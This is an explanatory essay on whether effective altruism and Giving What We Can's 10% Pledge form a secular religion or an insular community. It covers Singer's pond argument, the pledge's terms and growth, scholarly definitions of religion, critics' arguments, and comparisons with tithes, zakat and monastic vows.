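# Effective altruism's 10% giving pledge: is it a secular religion, and is its community insular?

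## The 10% pledge and the movement around it

Effective altruism (EA) is both the project of using evidence and reasoning to find what helps others most and the movement of people who act on what they find. Its best-known commitment is the 10% Pledge. Pledgers publicly promise to give at least a tenth of their income, for life or until they retire, to the organisations they think most effective at helping others. Giving What We Can (GWWC), a charity that began in Oxford in 2009, runs the pledge and lists those who sign on its page *A powerful community of effective givers*, which showed 11,476 people from 122 countries in mid-November 2026.

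The movement is larger than the list of pledgers and has no membership list of its own. Jamil (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, estimates that it includes tens of thousands of people. This is a loose figure from a supporter, published in the newsletter of Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work did much to start the movement. EA has also become famous recently. In October 2026 *The Economist* put it on the cover and, as Puel (2026) notes in *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, called it the most important idea of the century.

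### The child in the pond

The argument at the root of the movement is almost forty years older than GWWC. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote about nine million refugees from East Bengal. Their relief would cost £464 million for a year, and the world had so far provided £65 million. He assumes, without defending it, that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. His main principle is that if it is "in our power to prevent something bad from happening", and we can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", then "we ought, morally, to do it". A comparable sacrifice, for Singer, means causing something else as bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a good that matters as much.

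Singer also offers a weaker version, which he thinks is enough for his argument. It requires people to prevent only "something very bad", and only when they can do so without sacrificing anything "morally significant". In his illustration, now better known than the principle, someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. Wading in will muddy the walker's clothes, but that is trivial compared with a child's death, so the walker ought to wade in.

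Few people dispute that the walker should save the child drowning in the pond. Singer's principle is harder to accept because it makes no allowance for distance, so a stranger on another continent has the same claim on the walker as a neighbour's child. It also makes no allowance for the number of other people who could help. Singer considers the objection that nobody owes more than £5 because, if everyone in comfortable circumstances gave that much, the refugees would have enough. That conclusion holds only if everyone does give £5. They don't, so a person who gives more will prevent more suffering.

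If Singer is right, giving to famine relief is a duty rather than generosity, and it is wrong to buy new clothes just to look well dressed when the money could have kept someone from starving. The strong version of his principle seems to require people to keep giving until another gift would hurt them as much as it would help the recipient.

Singer considered the objection that this revises ordinary morality too drastically. He answered that the way people actually judge does not affect whether his argument is sound. A more practical objection, which he traced to the philosophers Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, is that ordinary people will stop complying with a moral code altogether if it demands far more than they are capable of. Singer granted that how much a code should demand is a hard empirical question. But he thought a proposal to give half sounds absurd where a wealthy man who gives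 5 percent is considered very generous, because people's conduct depends a great deal on what those around them do and expect.

The 10% Pledge reflects both sides of that exchange. Pledgers give publicly, hoping to change what other people expect of themselves. A tenth is also far less than Singer's principle requires of most people in rich countries, so a good number of them might give that much.

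### What a dollar buys

Singer's principle does not determine which charity to give to. Effective altruists think this choice matters enormously, perhaps more than the amount given. According to Giving What We Can's *The 🔸10% Pledge*, some charities can easily do 100 times as much good with a dollar as others. That ratio depends heavily on which charity is the baseline, so the cost of saving a life is more informative. On the same page, Giving What We Can estimates that giving about $200 a month to charities recommended by GiveWell, a research organisation that looks for the most cost-effective programmes, could save a life every two years, or one life for about $4,800.

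GiveWell's totals imply a similar price. GiveWell (2026) reported directing $427 million to programmes in 2025 and estimated that they would save 86,000 lives, or a little under $5,000 per life. The two figures are not independent, since both rest on GiveWell's research. Ordinary donors seem to have little idea how much charities differ. *We match donations to the charities of your choice*, the front page of the donation-matching service Giving Multiplier, cites a 2020 paper by Lucius Caviola and colleagues whose title states that donors "vastly underestimate" these differences.

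### The founding and the promise

Toby Ord, an ethics researcher at Oxford, launched Giving What We Can (GWWC) in November 2009 with his wife, Bernadette Young, who was training as a physician, and fellow philosopher William MacAskill. By its own count, GWWC had 23 founding members. Singer joined that month, as did the economist Michael Kremer, who later won a Nobel prize. Ord planned to live on £20,000 a year and give away the rest. He said at the time that he had no religious motive.

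Giving What We Can's *Pledge to give* contains the full text of the short statement people sign today. Signers recognise that part of their income could do a lot of good, and that they can live comfortably on less. Each pledges to give "at least 10% of what I earn", from a stated date and "for the rest of my life or until the day I retire", to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others". They do this "freely, openly, and sincerely". The pledge does not include Singer's "ought" or mention effective altruism. The early wording was narrower and referred to doing good in the developing world. GWWC opened the pledge to other causes only in late 2014, after a long discussion among members.

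GWWC publishes recommendations in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes, but pledgers may give to any organisation they sincerely believe to be among the most effective.

Income normally means gross salary, wages or self-employed earnings. Giving What We Can's *Is the income Pledge based on pre-tax income or post-tax income?* recommends using pre-tax income when donations are tax-deductible and allows post-tax income when they are not. So a person who earns $60,000 and takes home $45,000 would give $6,000 a year if the gifts are deductible and could give $4,500 if they aren't. The organization admits that no simple rule fits everyone and encourages pledgers to define the tenth in whatever way makes sense to them. Since late 2023, pledgers have also been able to name a percentage of their wealth, in which case they give that percentage or the tenth of their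 income each year, whichever is larger.

The timing is also fairly flexible. Giving What We Can allows members to give less in a bad year and make it up later, or to combine several years' gifts for tax reasons. Students don't have to give any of their loans or money from their parents, but Giving What We Can says that by convention they give at least 1% of their spending money.

The pledge has no legal force and is, according to Giving What We Can (GWWC), "enforced solely by your own conscience". Pledgers can record their donations in GWWC's database, but they don't have to. To leave, they fill in one online form. GWWC's *How can I resign or unpledge for my pledge?* explains that GWWC then ends the pledge and removes the person's name from the members list. Former members may rejoin.

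Giving What We Can's *What is the Pledge?* describes other options for people who want to promise less or more. The Trial Pledge commits them to giving at least 1% of their income for a period they choose. In mid-November 2026, 1,819 people had a current Trial Pledge and another 5,694 had completed one. The main pledge sets 10% as a minimum, and some members give 20% or even half. The Further Pledge is for those who, like Ord, set themselves a living allowance and give away everything above it. GWWC's pledge page showed 22 people who had taken it in September 2026. Companies can pledge a tenth of their profits.

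### The orange diamond

Until July 2024 the main pledge was named after GWWC. Giving What We Can (2024) said it changed the name to "10% Pledge" partly because people confused the old name with similar ones, such as the Giving Pledge for billionaires. At the same time it asked pledgers to put a small orange diamond emoji (🔸) beside their names on social media, and trial pledgers a blue one (🔹). It hoped people would get curious about the diamonds and look them up.

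In *Signaling with Small Orange Diamonds*, a pledger who blogs as jefftk (2024) says he joined in because he wants a culture in which substantial, thoughtful giving is normal, and he finds it hard to see how one could grow if people keep their giving private. The symbol has had a mixed reception within the movement. Some worry that among people who already know one another, a badge for donors puts pressure on everyone without one.

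### How the pledge has grown

Growth was slow at first. The University of Oxford (2022) dates the 300th member to January 2013 and counted more than 7,000 by March 2022. GWWC announced the 10,000th in August 2025. The yearly intake has been rising: about 600 people took the pledge in 2023 and about 900 in 2024, and Giving What We Can reported 24% more new pledges in 2025, which made roughly 1,100. (That percentage describes the intake. Total membership grew by something more like a tenth.)

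Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) set a target of about 1,500 new pledges for the year, as part of a goal of a million pledgers by 2040. The list stood at 11,028 in mid-June 2026, 11,222 in early September and 11,476 in mid-November, or about 1% of the 2040 goal. It grew by about 90 a month from June to November, while the target implies 125 new pledges a month. The comparison is a bit unfair to Giving What We Can, because resignations reduce the total and the December giving season was still to come.

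Giving What We Can keeps members on its list after they retire or die, and removes them only if they resign. The number of people giving a tenth of their income this year must therefore be smaller than the number on the list.

### Pledging and belonging

The pledge is part of a movement with several institutions. The Centre for Effective Altruism began in 2012 as an umbrella for GWWC and its sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good through their work. GWWC left the Centre in 2024 to become a separate charity, and the Centre now mainly supports the wider community. Members publish research and argue with one another on the EA Forum website, and meet at EA Global conferences. *Getting Good* (Levov, 2026), an essay on the movement, is set at one of these conferences, held in a hotel near Times Square in October 2025. Many people enter the movement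 through local and university groups, which hold talks and discussions.

The movement also has large funders, chiefly Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), which spends much of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. More money may come from Anthropic, an AI company with close ties to the movement. It recently went public, and Puel cites a press estimate that up to $156 billion could flow from it to philanthropy. Pledgers' gifts are modest by comparison. By mid-November 2026 GWWC had counted $396 million in donations through the 10% and Trial Pledges since 2009, less than GiveWell directed in 2025 alone.

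A person can be active in all of this without pledging. GWWC suggests that people who are not ready to pledge join an effective altruism group, and someone who has taken a badly paid job at a charity may reasonably think they are already doing their share. Pledgers, in turn, don't have to join a group, attend meetings or profess any beliefs beyond the few sentences they sign. Since 2024 they have been able to sign through partner organisations, such as the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden. Some of these partners wanted their audiences to be able to pledge without having to learn what GWWC was.

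Still, the two populations overlap, and GWWC recruits at effective altruism events. In 2025, its pledge booths at EA Global and related conferences, together with its partnerships, brought in about 30% of new pledges, but it is unclear how much of that came from the booths alone.

Critics say the pledge and the people around it form a secular religion, meaning a movement without gods that serves the purposes of a religion or shares most of its features. On this view, the pledge is a tithe, a tenth of income given as a religious duty, and the movement is its church. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, goes further and calls EA "a dangerous cult". Under the heading "EA Televangelists", Torres discusses Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and protégé of MacAskill who went to prison for fraud.

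The other claim is that the community is insular, meaning that its members get their information, criticism and relationships mostly from one another. This is a separate question from whether the movement is a religion, since a secular group could be insular and many churches might not be. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes this criticism of the movement's funding. Effective altruists speak of widening moral concern to distant strangers, but the article contends that in their funding "the circle increasingly ends at other effective altruists".

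## What makes a movement without gods a religion

Whether effective altruism is a secular religion depends on how religion is defined, and scholars have never agreed on a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion*, the Latin *religio* meant something like scrupulousness or felt obligation, which could come from a promise that didn't involve the gods. In that sense, anyone who conscientiously keeps the 10% Pledge has *religio*. Writers began to treat religion as a general category, with Christianity as one member, only in early modern Europe, and they have disputed what belongs in it ever since.

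Most modern definitions of religion are either substantive or functional. Substantive definitions identify religions by what they are about, usually gods or other superhuman beings. Functional definitions identify them by what they do, such as binding a group together or answering ultimate questions.

Scholars test both definitions on borderline cases. Bailey, in *Surrogates For Religion*, lists sport, communism and Southern Buddhism among the usual ones. Southern, or Theravada, Buddhism has no creator god, yet almost everyone calls it a religion. Soviet communism was officially atheist but had martyrs, canonical texts and a founder's embalmed body. Football fans gather every week and sing. Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) is another good test because its members turn to a "Higher Power" for help in staying sober, while the organisation denies that it is a religion. A definition that excludes Theravada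 Buddhism is too narrow, and one that includes every football crowd is probably too broad, but it is less clear whether a definition should include AA or communism.

### Gods, spirits and an unseen order

The anthropologist Edward Tylor gave the shortest substantive definition of religion in 1871, "belief in spiritual beings". He wanted a broad definition because Europeans of his time often described other peoples as too primitive to have any religion, and he thought they were merely refusing the word to practices unlike their own. Melford Spiro, an anthropologist who worked in Burma, proposed a more exact version in 1966, quoted in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society as "an institution consisting of culturally patterned interaction with culturally postulated super-human beings". This requires people to do something together, so one person's hunch that something must have made the universe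 is not a religion.

Communism and football fail both tests. AA passes in part, because many members pray to their Higher Power, while others use the phrase to mean little more than the group itself. Theravada Buddhism fails Tylor's test if judged by its doctrine, because its account of how suffering arises and ends involves no god. Spiro looked instead at what Burmese Buddhists do. They deal with spirits and revere a Buddha whose powers far exceed an ordinary person's.

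Other scholars widened the definition. In 1902 William James described religion as belief in "an unseen order" to which people should adjust themselves, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz required a conception of "a general order of existence". The law of karma and the Dao fit these descriptions. Theravada Buddhism also qualifies, because its teaching that everything arises in dependence on other things is an account of reality as a whole. This broader definition now seems to be dominant, but it makes communism harder to exclude, because official Soviet philosophy held that the same laws of matter governed nature and history, which seems close to a general order of existence.

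EA fails Tylor's and Spiro's tests because it has no spirits. Members who believe in God did not get that belief from EA. Leah Libresco Sargeant, who discussed the Good Samaritan and effective altruism on a podcast from the Christian magazine Plough (2023), considers herself an effective altruist. Roser and Riedener's *Effective Altruism and Religion* introduces a volume on the synergies and tensions between the two. This suggests that EA can accompany a faith without replacing it. It doesn't quite prove that EA is not a religion, because people can practice two religions at once, as many in Japan do when they take part in both Buddhist and Shinto rites.

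Whether effective altruism involves an unseen order is harder to settle. Some effective altruists, including Singer, believe in moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, and no instrument can detect such truths. The philosopher of religion Kevin Schilbrack proposed that religions concern "superempirical" things, which are neither observable nor the product of anything observable. He wanted a criterion that covers Allah and the Dao but not nations or economies. Objective moral truths might well meet it, but many mathematicians think numbers might too. An effective altruist can also reject the idea of moral truth and still give money for bednets.

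### Solidarity and ultimate problems

Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, defined religion in a way that does not require gods. In *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912), he described a religion as a system of beliefs and practices that concern sacred things, which are "things set apart and forbidden", and that unite their followers into "a single moral community called a Church". He also wrote at the start of the book that "there are no religions that are false", meaning that every religion corresponds to something real, namely the society that practises it.

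Theravada Buddhism easily qualifies as a religion without gods, and so does Soviet communism, with its parades and its mausoleum. Football comes uncomfortably close. Datta and Milbrandt (2014), in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life*, an article named after Durkheim's book, present World Cup football as a modern case of collective effervescence, his term for the excitement a crowd generates and shares. Their evidence includes the buzz of vuvuzelas from televisions around the world. They also separate Durkheim's idea of the sacred from religion proper, which seems wise, since a supporter may treat the club's colours as sacred without the club being a church.

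Other functional definitions depend on what religion does for a person's outlook. For the theologian Paul Tillich, a religion is whatever dominant concern organises someone's values. BiblicalTraining's *Sociology of Religion* gives the sociologist Milton Yinger's definition as a system of beliefs and practices by which people "struggle with the ultimate problems of human life". Yinger was willing to include a secular faith that science and technology will one day solve all our problems. Thomas Luckmann went furthest, arguing in *The Invisible Religion* (1967) that people are already religious when they rise above their biology and become selves with a shared view of the world. That definition covers every normally socialised adult, including both effective altruists and their critics.

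Scholars have therefore used functional definitions to classify capitalism, nationalism, white supremacy and anti-racism as religions. These definitions can also exclude practices that look religious to other people. By Durkheim's standard, a Thai villager who wears an amulet against forest spirits is practising magic rather than religion, because the amulet doesn't unite anyone. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Definition Of Religion* adds the practical objection that scholars who count more of social life as religious will be able to see less secularisation.

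On Tillich's definition, EA is a religion for only some members. It might be one for a person who chose a career, a city and a diet by asking what would do the most good. But a pledger who gives a tenth by standing order and thinks about it twice a year has some other dominant concern, or several. EA also fits Yinger's definition only in part. Effective altruists struggle with suffering, and those who work to prevent human extinction struggle with death. But Yinger had in mind a leap of faith that lets people believe suffering and evil will someday be defeated. GiveWell's estimates offer no such assurance, since they cover only the cost of reducing some suffering.

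| Definition | Theravada Buddhism | Alcoholics Anonymous | Soviet communism | Football fandom | Effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylor: spiritual beings | In practice, less so in doctrine | In part | No | No | No |
| Spiro: dealings with superhuman beings | Yes | In part | No | No | No |
| Geertz: a general order of existence | Yes | In part | Arguable | No | No |
| Durkheim: sacred things and one moral community | Yes | Probably | Yes | Arguable | Doubtful |
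| Tillich: a dominant concern | For the devout | For many members | For the committed | For some fans | For some members |
| Yinger: ultimate problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | In part |
| Luckmann: a self with a shared worldview | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Is anything sacred?

EA is a religion in Durkheim's sense only if its members set something apart and forbid people to treat it like ordinary things. The pledged tenth comes close, because pledgers separate it from the rest of their income and are not supposed to spend it on themselves. But they handle it in a practical way, and can postpone it or move it to another charity when the evidence changes.

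Human life is a more serious candidate. Many people regard it as sacred in that they refuse to put a price on it and take offence when others do. Effective altruists constantly put a price on it, and GiveWell's figure of roughly $5,000 per life saved is among their most useful numbers. They would reply that refusing to compare prices leads to more deaths. Durkheim might have called pricing lives a profane way to handle a sacred thing, and the practice explains some of the hostility toward the movement. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families". The insult works because its readers think families should not be compared with shrimp at all.

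The numbers rest on the principle that suffering matters equally wherever it happens. Members disagree about almost every application of it, including what it implies for shrimp. But someone who believed that foreign children matter less than local ones would be rejecting the project itself rather than taking a side in one of its debates. Equal worth does therefore resemble a sacred thing, but it is not unique to EA. Durkheim thought modern societies were already making the individual person sacred, and he wanted the state to celebrate "moral individualism" for everyone. If a belief in equal worth makes EA a religion, the human rights movement is one too, and arguably so is the French Republic.

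Then there is the single moral community. People who work at EA organisations, attend the conferences and share houses might belong to one. A person who signed the pledge through a German donation platform and has never met another pledger doesn't. Datta and Milbrandt describe religion in Durkheim's sense as a system of *obligatory* beliefs and practices, and members deny that EA has those. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit, told the news agency AFP at the October 2026 conference that EA is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", whose values people can interpret differently. (Members of a group are not always the best judges of how much it asks them to agree.)

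### Words for the cases in between

"Secular religion" began as a description of movements much more frightening than effective altruism. In *The Political Religions* (1938), the political philosopher Eric Voegelin argued that modern mass movements had put a state, a race or a class in God's place. In 1944 the French sociologist Raymond Aron, with Nazism and communism in mind, used the term "secular religions" for doctrines that replace a vanished faith and promise humanity's salvation in this world, in the distant future, through a social order still to be built.

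Longtermism, the view within EA that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks of the present, similarly asks people to make sacrifices now for an enormous good they won't live to see. But longtermists mostly want to keep humanity from going extinct so that later generations can decide what to do. They have no plan for a final social order and no mass party to impose one.

Bailey's *Secular Religion* uses the phrase in a milder sense, for a chosen programme of commitment, such as humanism, that followers ideally express in their whole lives. Bailey distinguishes sincere cases, where founders borrow religious forms for purposes they believe in, from political religions, where leaders use those forms to manipulate people. EA's most dedicated members fit his description, but the pledge alone does not, because it covers only a tenth of income and no other part of life.

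The sociologist Arthur Greil used "quasi-religion" for groups that deal with the sacred but don't fit the ordinary American idea of a religion. Robbins, in *Quasi-Religions*, gives New Age groups, witchcraft and Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) as examples. Greil and David Rudy examined AA in *Is Alcoholics Anonymous a Religious Organization?* and concluded that the term fits because AA depends on a tension between the sacred and the secular. AA grew out of a Christian revival movement and gives its members' lives meaning. But it denies being religious so that it can treat more people, and describes itself as "spiritual" instead. EA has no such tension. Few effective altruists call their giving spiritual, and there is no talk of a Higher Power to put newcomers off.

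Another of Greil and Rudy's concepts may suit EA better. An identity transformation organisation is any organisation that tries to change who people are. Greil argued that all such organisations share features, whether or not they are religious. EA groups try to change how people give, and often what they do for a living. If these groups resemble churches, it may be because both try to change people.

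Bailey's own term was "implicit religion". He defined it in several ways, including as people's commitments and as "intensive concerns with extensive effects". The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Implicit Religion* presents the idea as a corrective to looking for religion only in specialised institutions and stated beliefs. By these definitions, any effective altruist would seem to have an implicit religion, but so would a serious gardener, someone training for a marathon or a parent bringing up a child with a serious illness. These examples support a long-standing complaint, noted in the Christian Research Association's *Edward Bailey and Implicit Religion*, that the idea is too vague to be very useful.

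### Seven dimensions

Ninian Smart, who helped establish religious studies as a university subject in Britain, described religions along seven dimensions in *The World's Religions* (1989): ritual, narrative, experiential, institutional, ethical, doctrinal and material. He didn't look for a single essence or set a number of dimensions that a movement must have, so the list is better for comparing movements than for deciding which ones are religions. Smart thought it could also describe Marxism and nationalism, but he was reluctant to call Marxism a religion when most Marxists defined themselves as opposed to religion.

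EA resembles a religion in its use of narrative. Levov writes that hearing the "Parable of the Shallow Pond" is a turning point for many young effective altruists. He first heard it in a talk at a college by Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, and wasn't persuaded. Back at the farm where he was working, he and his friends criticized effective altruism from every angle they could think of. Afterwards he tried to forget the story, but it began to bother him. The scene would fit in a conversion memoir. Levov seems aware of that, and he also compares Singer's essay to biblical poetry. The movement has an origin story too. Singer writes in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* that the students he met at Oxford "were not trying to start a movement" but to answer a simple question.

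Still, philosophers often invent cases like the pond so that others can challenge the principle behind them. Levov did so by asking why he owed anything to someone with whom he had no connection. The Good Samaritan may be as fictional as the child in the pond, but Christians have a reason to accept the parable's lesson because Jesus taught it. Singer has no such authority over people who consider the pond.

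Levov also found something like a creed. At the 2025 EA Global conference in New York, a young man gave him a shirt with drawings of birds and three captions: the world is awful, it is better than it once was, and it can still be much better. Below them was the line "All are true", which resembles the closing affirmation of a creed. But the captions adapt a slogan that Max Roser, the economist who founded Our World in Data, used to sum up statistics on child mortality. Someone could check the second caption and find it false, and members do not have to recite or believe any of them.

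EA's doctrine is more than a slogan. Its members have written at length about impartiality, uncertainty and the value of future people, but they disagree about what follows from these ideas and have different priorities. Robinson told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that it would be false to equate EA with it, and that global health has received much more money for many years.

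EA most clearly resembles a religion in its ethical dimension, since it makes real demands on people. This is probably also the least informative resemblance, because veganism and the medical profession make such demands too.

EA has organisations, conferences and local groups, which may be what the writer Linda Kinstler had in mind when she called it a "kind of church". It has no clergy or head, and the Centre for Effective Altruism doesn't direct it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that he is glad EA has no leader, even if this means that sometimes "the story doesn't get told". Many Quakers also worship without clergy, so the lack of clergy doesn't settle whether EA is a religion. The podcast conversation *Byrne Hobart and Dwarkesh Patel on hardcore believers* describes another difference, which is that Christianity's most serious believers can become monks, and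 a monastery limits the damage they might do. EA has no monasteries, so its most extreme risk-takers stay in the wider world and do things like founding cryptocurrency companies.

EA has little ritual. The conferences, the December giving season and the signing of the pledge might count, but members don't worship anything or meet on a fixed holy day. The nearest thing to a liturgy is the Secular Solstice, a gathering with songs and speeches held each December by the rationalists, a neighbouring group whose community overlaps with EA. The material dimension of religion is even less present. EA has its orange diamonds and shirts, but no one would be shocked to see a member use an old conference shirt as a rag, whereas people have been prosecuted for mistreating a flag.

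Evidence about experience comes mostly from personal accounts. Levov felt a nagging conscience. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the 2026 conference, told AFP that EA's turn to AI had at first put him off, and that he had been "totally wrong about it". Both describe a change of mind, perhaps with some guilt, rather than awe or communion. *Fractal altruism and Quakers* describes how its writer, a "relatively hardcore" EA member since 2018, joined the Quakers in 2022 because of mental health problems that EA had partly caused. The writer reports that this worked and cost less than therapy.

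EA is strong on stories and ethics, moderately strong on doctrine and institutions, and weak on ritual, objects and experience. Football fandom is nearly the reverse, with chants, scarves and ecstasy but very little doctrine and no particular ethics. Soviet communism differed from both in having all seven dimensions. A critic could call any of the three a religion by choosing which dimensions to count.

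### What the critics mean

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, has called effective altruism the "secular religion of the elites". The word "elites" matters at least as much as "religion". Wenar's 2024 attack on the movement in *Wired* is largely about aid and accountability. He argues that distant donors count the lives they save, neglect the harm their projects may do, and don't have to answer to the people they affect. In this sense, a religion is something that gives powerful people confidence in their own goodness. Wenar's criticisms could be right even if EA met none of the definitions in the table, and foreign aid ministries with no philosophy have faced the same complaint.

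In *A Religion Without God*, an article in the Columbia Political Review, student Evan Sanders makes a more historical claim and sees EA as a revival of Calvinism. Sanders argues that Calvinists thought of wealth as something to use in God's honour, much as effective altruists justify earning a fortune by planning to give it away. Calvinists also trusted divine providence to guide humanity over the long term, while longtermists want to guide it themselves. Finally, Calvinists believed God had chosen an elect, and Sanders thinks EA has one too, made up of people whose success in the market seems to show that they should manage the future.

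The parallel about earning is partly fair, since some effective altruists did take highly paid jobs in order to donate, most famously Bankman-Fried. But Sanders says that both groups use stewardship to justify hoarding money, which doesn't fit people who promise to give it away. He relies heavily on Elon Musk, who has praised MacAskill's writing on the long-term future but is not a typical effective altruist. He also presents as standard EA doctrine a passage proposing that people can often ignore an action's effects over the first hundred or even thousand years, although the money Robinson describes has gone mainly to people who are ill or poor now. And Calvin's God chose the elect without regard to merit, so a group that judges people by their results lacks the most distinctive part of Calvinism. Even if all the parallels held, they would show only that EA's ideology justifies wealth as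 some Protestants did, which could be true of a movement that was not a religion.

In *Rented Virtue*, Manidis and Qureshi make the opposite complaint, that EA is not religious enough. They acknowledge that it has "quasi-religious features": doctrine, demanding standards, a community with its own language, and apocalyptic urgency. They call longtermism a "secular eschatology", a substitute for the last judgment that provides the same sense of cosmic importance. But they think EA lacks formation. A religion, they argue, shapes people over a lifetime through practice, community and discipline, and "does not let you leave when it becomes costly".

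Manidis, who grew up as a Quaker, and Qureshi take the English Quakers of the eighteenth century as their model. A Quaker merchant who cheated a customer had to face his whole meeting, which could expel him. Customers knew this, so they trusted Quakers. Manidis and Qureshi argue that EA let people reach moral seriousness through calculation, without comparable accountability to a community. As a result, its urgency either becomes excessive, as they think it did with Bankman-Fried, or fades when the catastrophe stays abstract year after year. Older religions regulate that urgency with rituals and a calendar of feasts and fasts.

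This is the most interesting of the three criticisms, and *Fractal altruism and Quakers* reads almost like a case study for it. It also fits the pledge, which a person can leave by filling in a form. But it is too strict to require that a religion keep people from leaving. People leave churches all the time, often when membership becomes demanding, and most modern congregations can't stop them. By that standard, many ordinary parishes wouldn't count as religious. The same essay also uses religious terms very loosely, calling the museum board a congregation, the gala a liturgy, naming rights a tithe, and jobs at Goldman Sachs and McKinsey "secular confirmation rites". We can't learn much about EA from a comparison that fits a museum and an investment bank equally well.

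### From "religion" to "irrational"

Manidis and Qureshi think religion is a good thing. More often, people who call EA a religion mean it as an accusation, and the accusation depends on an argument that they rarely spell out:

1. Effective altruism resembles a religion.
2. Religious people hold their beliefs on faith, without adequate evidence.
3. So effective altruists hold their beliefs on faith.

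Effective altruism may resemble a church in having a founding story and asking for money, but these similarities don't show that it is a religion. The important similarity would be believing things without evidence, and neither feature makes people do that. Medical schools, for example, also have founding stories and ask for money.

The word "religion" also tends to change its meaning between the premises. The first is most plausible on a functional definition, under which a religion is whatever unites people or organises their values. The second is about people's grounds for belief. Durkheim's definition doesn't mention those grounds, and Tylor, who did care about belief, insisted that religious ideas were rational attempts to answer questions that all people face. A person can repair the first premise by including faith in the definition. *Defining Religion*, a chapter in *Oxford Studies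 in Philosophy of Religion*, does something like this by arguing that religiosity requires community, faith and imagination. But then, to establish that EA is a religion, one must first show that its members rely on faith, which was supposed to be the conclusion.

The second premise is too sweeping in any case. Theologians have spent centuries offering reasons to believe that God exists, whether or not those reasons are sound.

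EA's beliefs also differ too much for a single verdict. The claim that bednets prevent deaths from malaria is empirical, and researchers have tested it in randomised trials. The claim that AI might cause human extinction is a forecast based on argument and expert judgment, and no trial can settle it in advance. The belief that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a neighbour's is a moral premise. Singer assumed without proof that suffering and death from hunger are bad. If that counts as faith, then every moral argument relies on faith, because each has to start from an unproven premise.

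To support the charge, a critic would first need to identify a particular belief and show that effective altruists hold it more firmly than the evidence warrants. The critic would then need to show that something religion-like in the movement is responsible. For example, members might lose friends or jobs when they express doubt, or they might have built so much of their identity on the belief that they can't bring themselves to examine it. Since economists, aid workers and political activists are overconfident too, the critic would also need to show that effective altruists are more overconfident than similar people outside the movement, and became so after they joined.

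In 2017 GiveWell recommended No Lean Season, a programme that lent money to poor rural workers in Bangladesh so they could travel to find work between harvests. A large trial then found that the programme hadn't increased migration or incomes, and GiveWell withdrew the recommendation the next year. People who believed in the programme on faith would have kept recommending it. But giving up one programme among many is fairly easy. A better test would be how members treat someone who doubts the beliefs on which they have built their careers.

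## The pledge compared with tithes, zakat and vows

Critics who call the 10% Pledge a tithe are right about the number, since "tithe" comes from the Old English for "tenth". But Judaism, Christianity and Islam have asked people to give in several quite different ways, and the pledge is much closer to some of them than to others.

### What the religions require

The Old Testament tithe was more like a tax on farm produce than a donation. In the Book of Numbers, the Israelites owe a tenth to the Levites, the tribe that served at the sanctuary and had no territory of its own. In Deuteronomy, a family takes a tenth of its crops to the central sanctuary, later in Jerusalem, and eats it there in celebration. Every third year, the family instead leaves that tenth in its own town to feed Levites, foreigners, orphans and widows.

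Jewish scholars commonly read these passages as describing three separate tithes, though not all do. On that reading, the second and third tithes fell in different years, so a farmer set aside about a fifth of certain crops in most years. Only the third tithe was mainly for people in need, and the farmer's own household ate much of the second.

The modern church tithe is usually a tenth of a person's income, given to their own congregation. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints admits members to its temples only if they pay a full tithe, while most Protestant churches that teach tithing don't check whether members pay. According to *Take the 10% Pledge*, a guide from Christians for Impact, a group that encourages Christians to sign the pledge, most theologians agree that the New Testament does not make the tithe binding. The usual argument is that Paul freed Christians from the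 law of Moses, and that the early church shared its wealth without naming a percentage. Few Christians give close to a tenth, and the University of Notre Dame's *Passing the Plate* puts typical giving by American Christians at under 1% of earnings by some measures.

Zakat is one of the five pillars of Islam. The World Economic Forum (2017) describes it as an annual payment of 2.5% of a person's assets, which many Muslims consider the minimum they should give. It applies to wealth, such as cash, gold and investments, that is above a threshold and that the person has held for a lunar year, but not to their home. Crops and buried treasure have higher rates, up to 20%. The Quran names eight classes of recipient: the poor, the needy, zakat administrators, those whose hearts Muslims hope to win over, slaves seeking freedom, debtors, those working in God's cause, and stranded travellers. Mosques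 usually depend on separate voluntary gifts.

A religious vow is a promise to God. Catholic monks and nuns typically vow poverty, chastity and obedience for a few years and then for life, and they need permission from church authorities to leave. Giving What We Can's *How permanent is a giving pledge?* likewise calls the pledge "a promise, or oath". Some members compare it to marriage, in which people plan around a promise and deliberately make it hard to back out, though they know their lives might change so much that they break it. The Trial Pledge resembles a monk's temporary vows. But the pledge is not a promise to God, and pledgers don't need anyone's permission to leave. Giving What We Can has advised people who think a pledge must never be broken to make a temporary commitment instead.

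| | Old Testament tithe | Church tithe | Zakat | Monastic vows | 10% Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | The law of Moses | Scripture or church teaching | The Quran and Islamic law | A promise to God | A public promise |
| Rate and base | A tenth of produce, or about a fifth in all | A tenth of income | Usually 2.5% of wealth above a threshold | Often all personal property | At least a tenth of income, with an optional share of wealth |
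| Recipients | Levites, the poor and the farmer's own feast | Mostly the giver's congregation | Eight classes, chiefly the poor | The order, relatives or the poor | Organisations the giver thinks most effective |
| Enforcement | Religious authorities and custom | Conscience, or loss of privileges in some churches | Conscience, or the state in a few countries | Superiors and church law | Conscience |
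| Public? | In part | Usually not | Either | Yes | Yes, by default |
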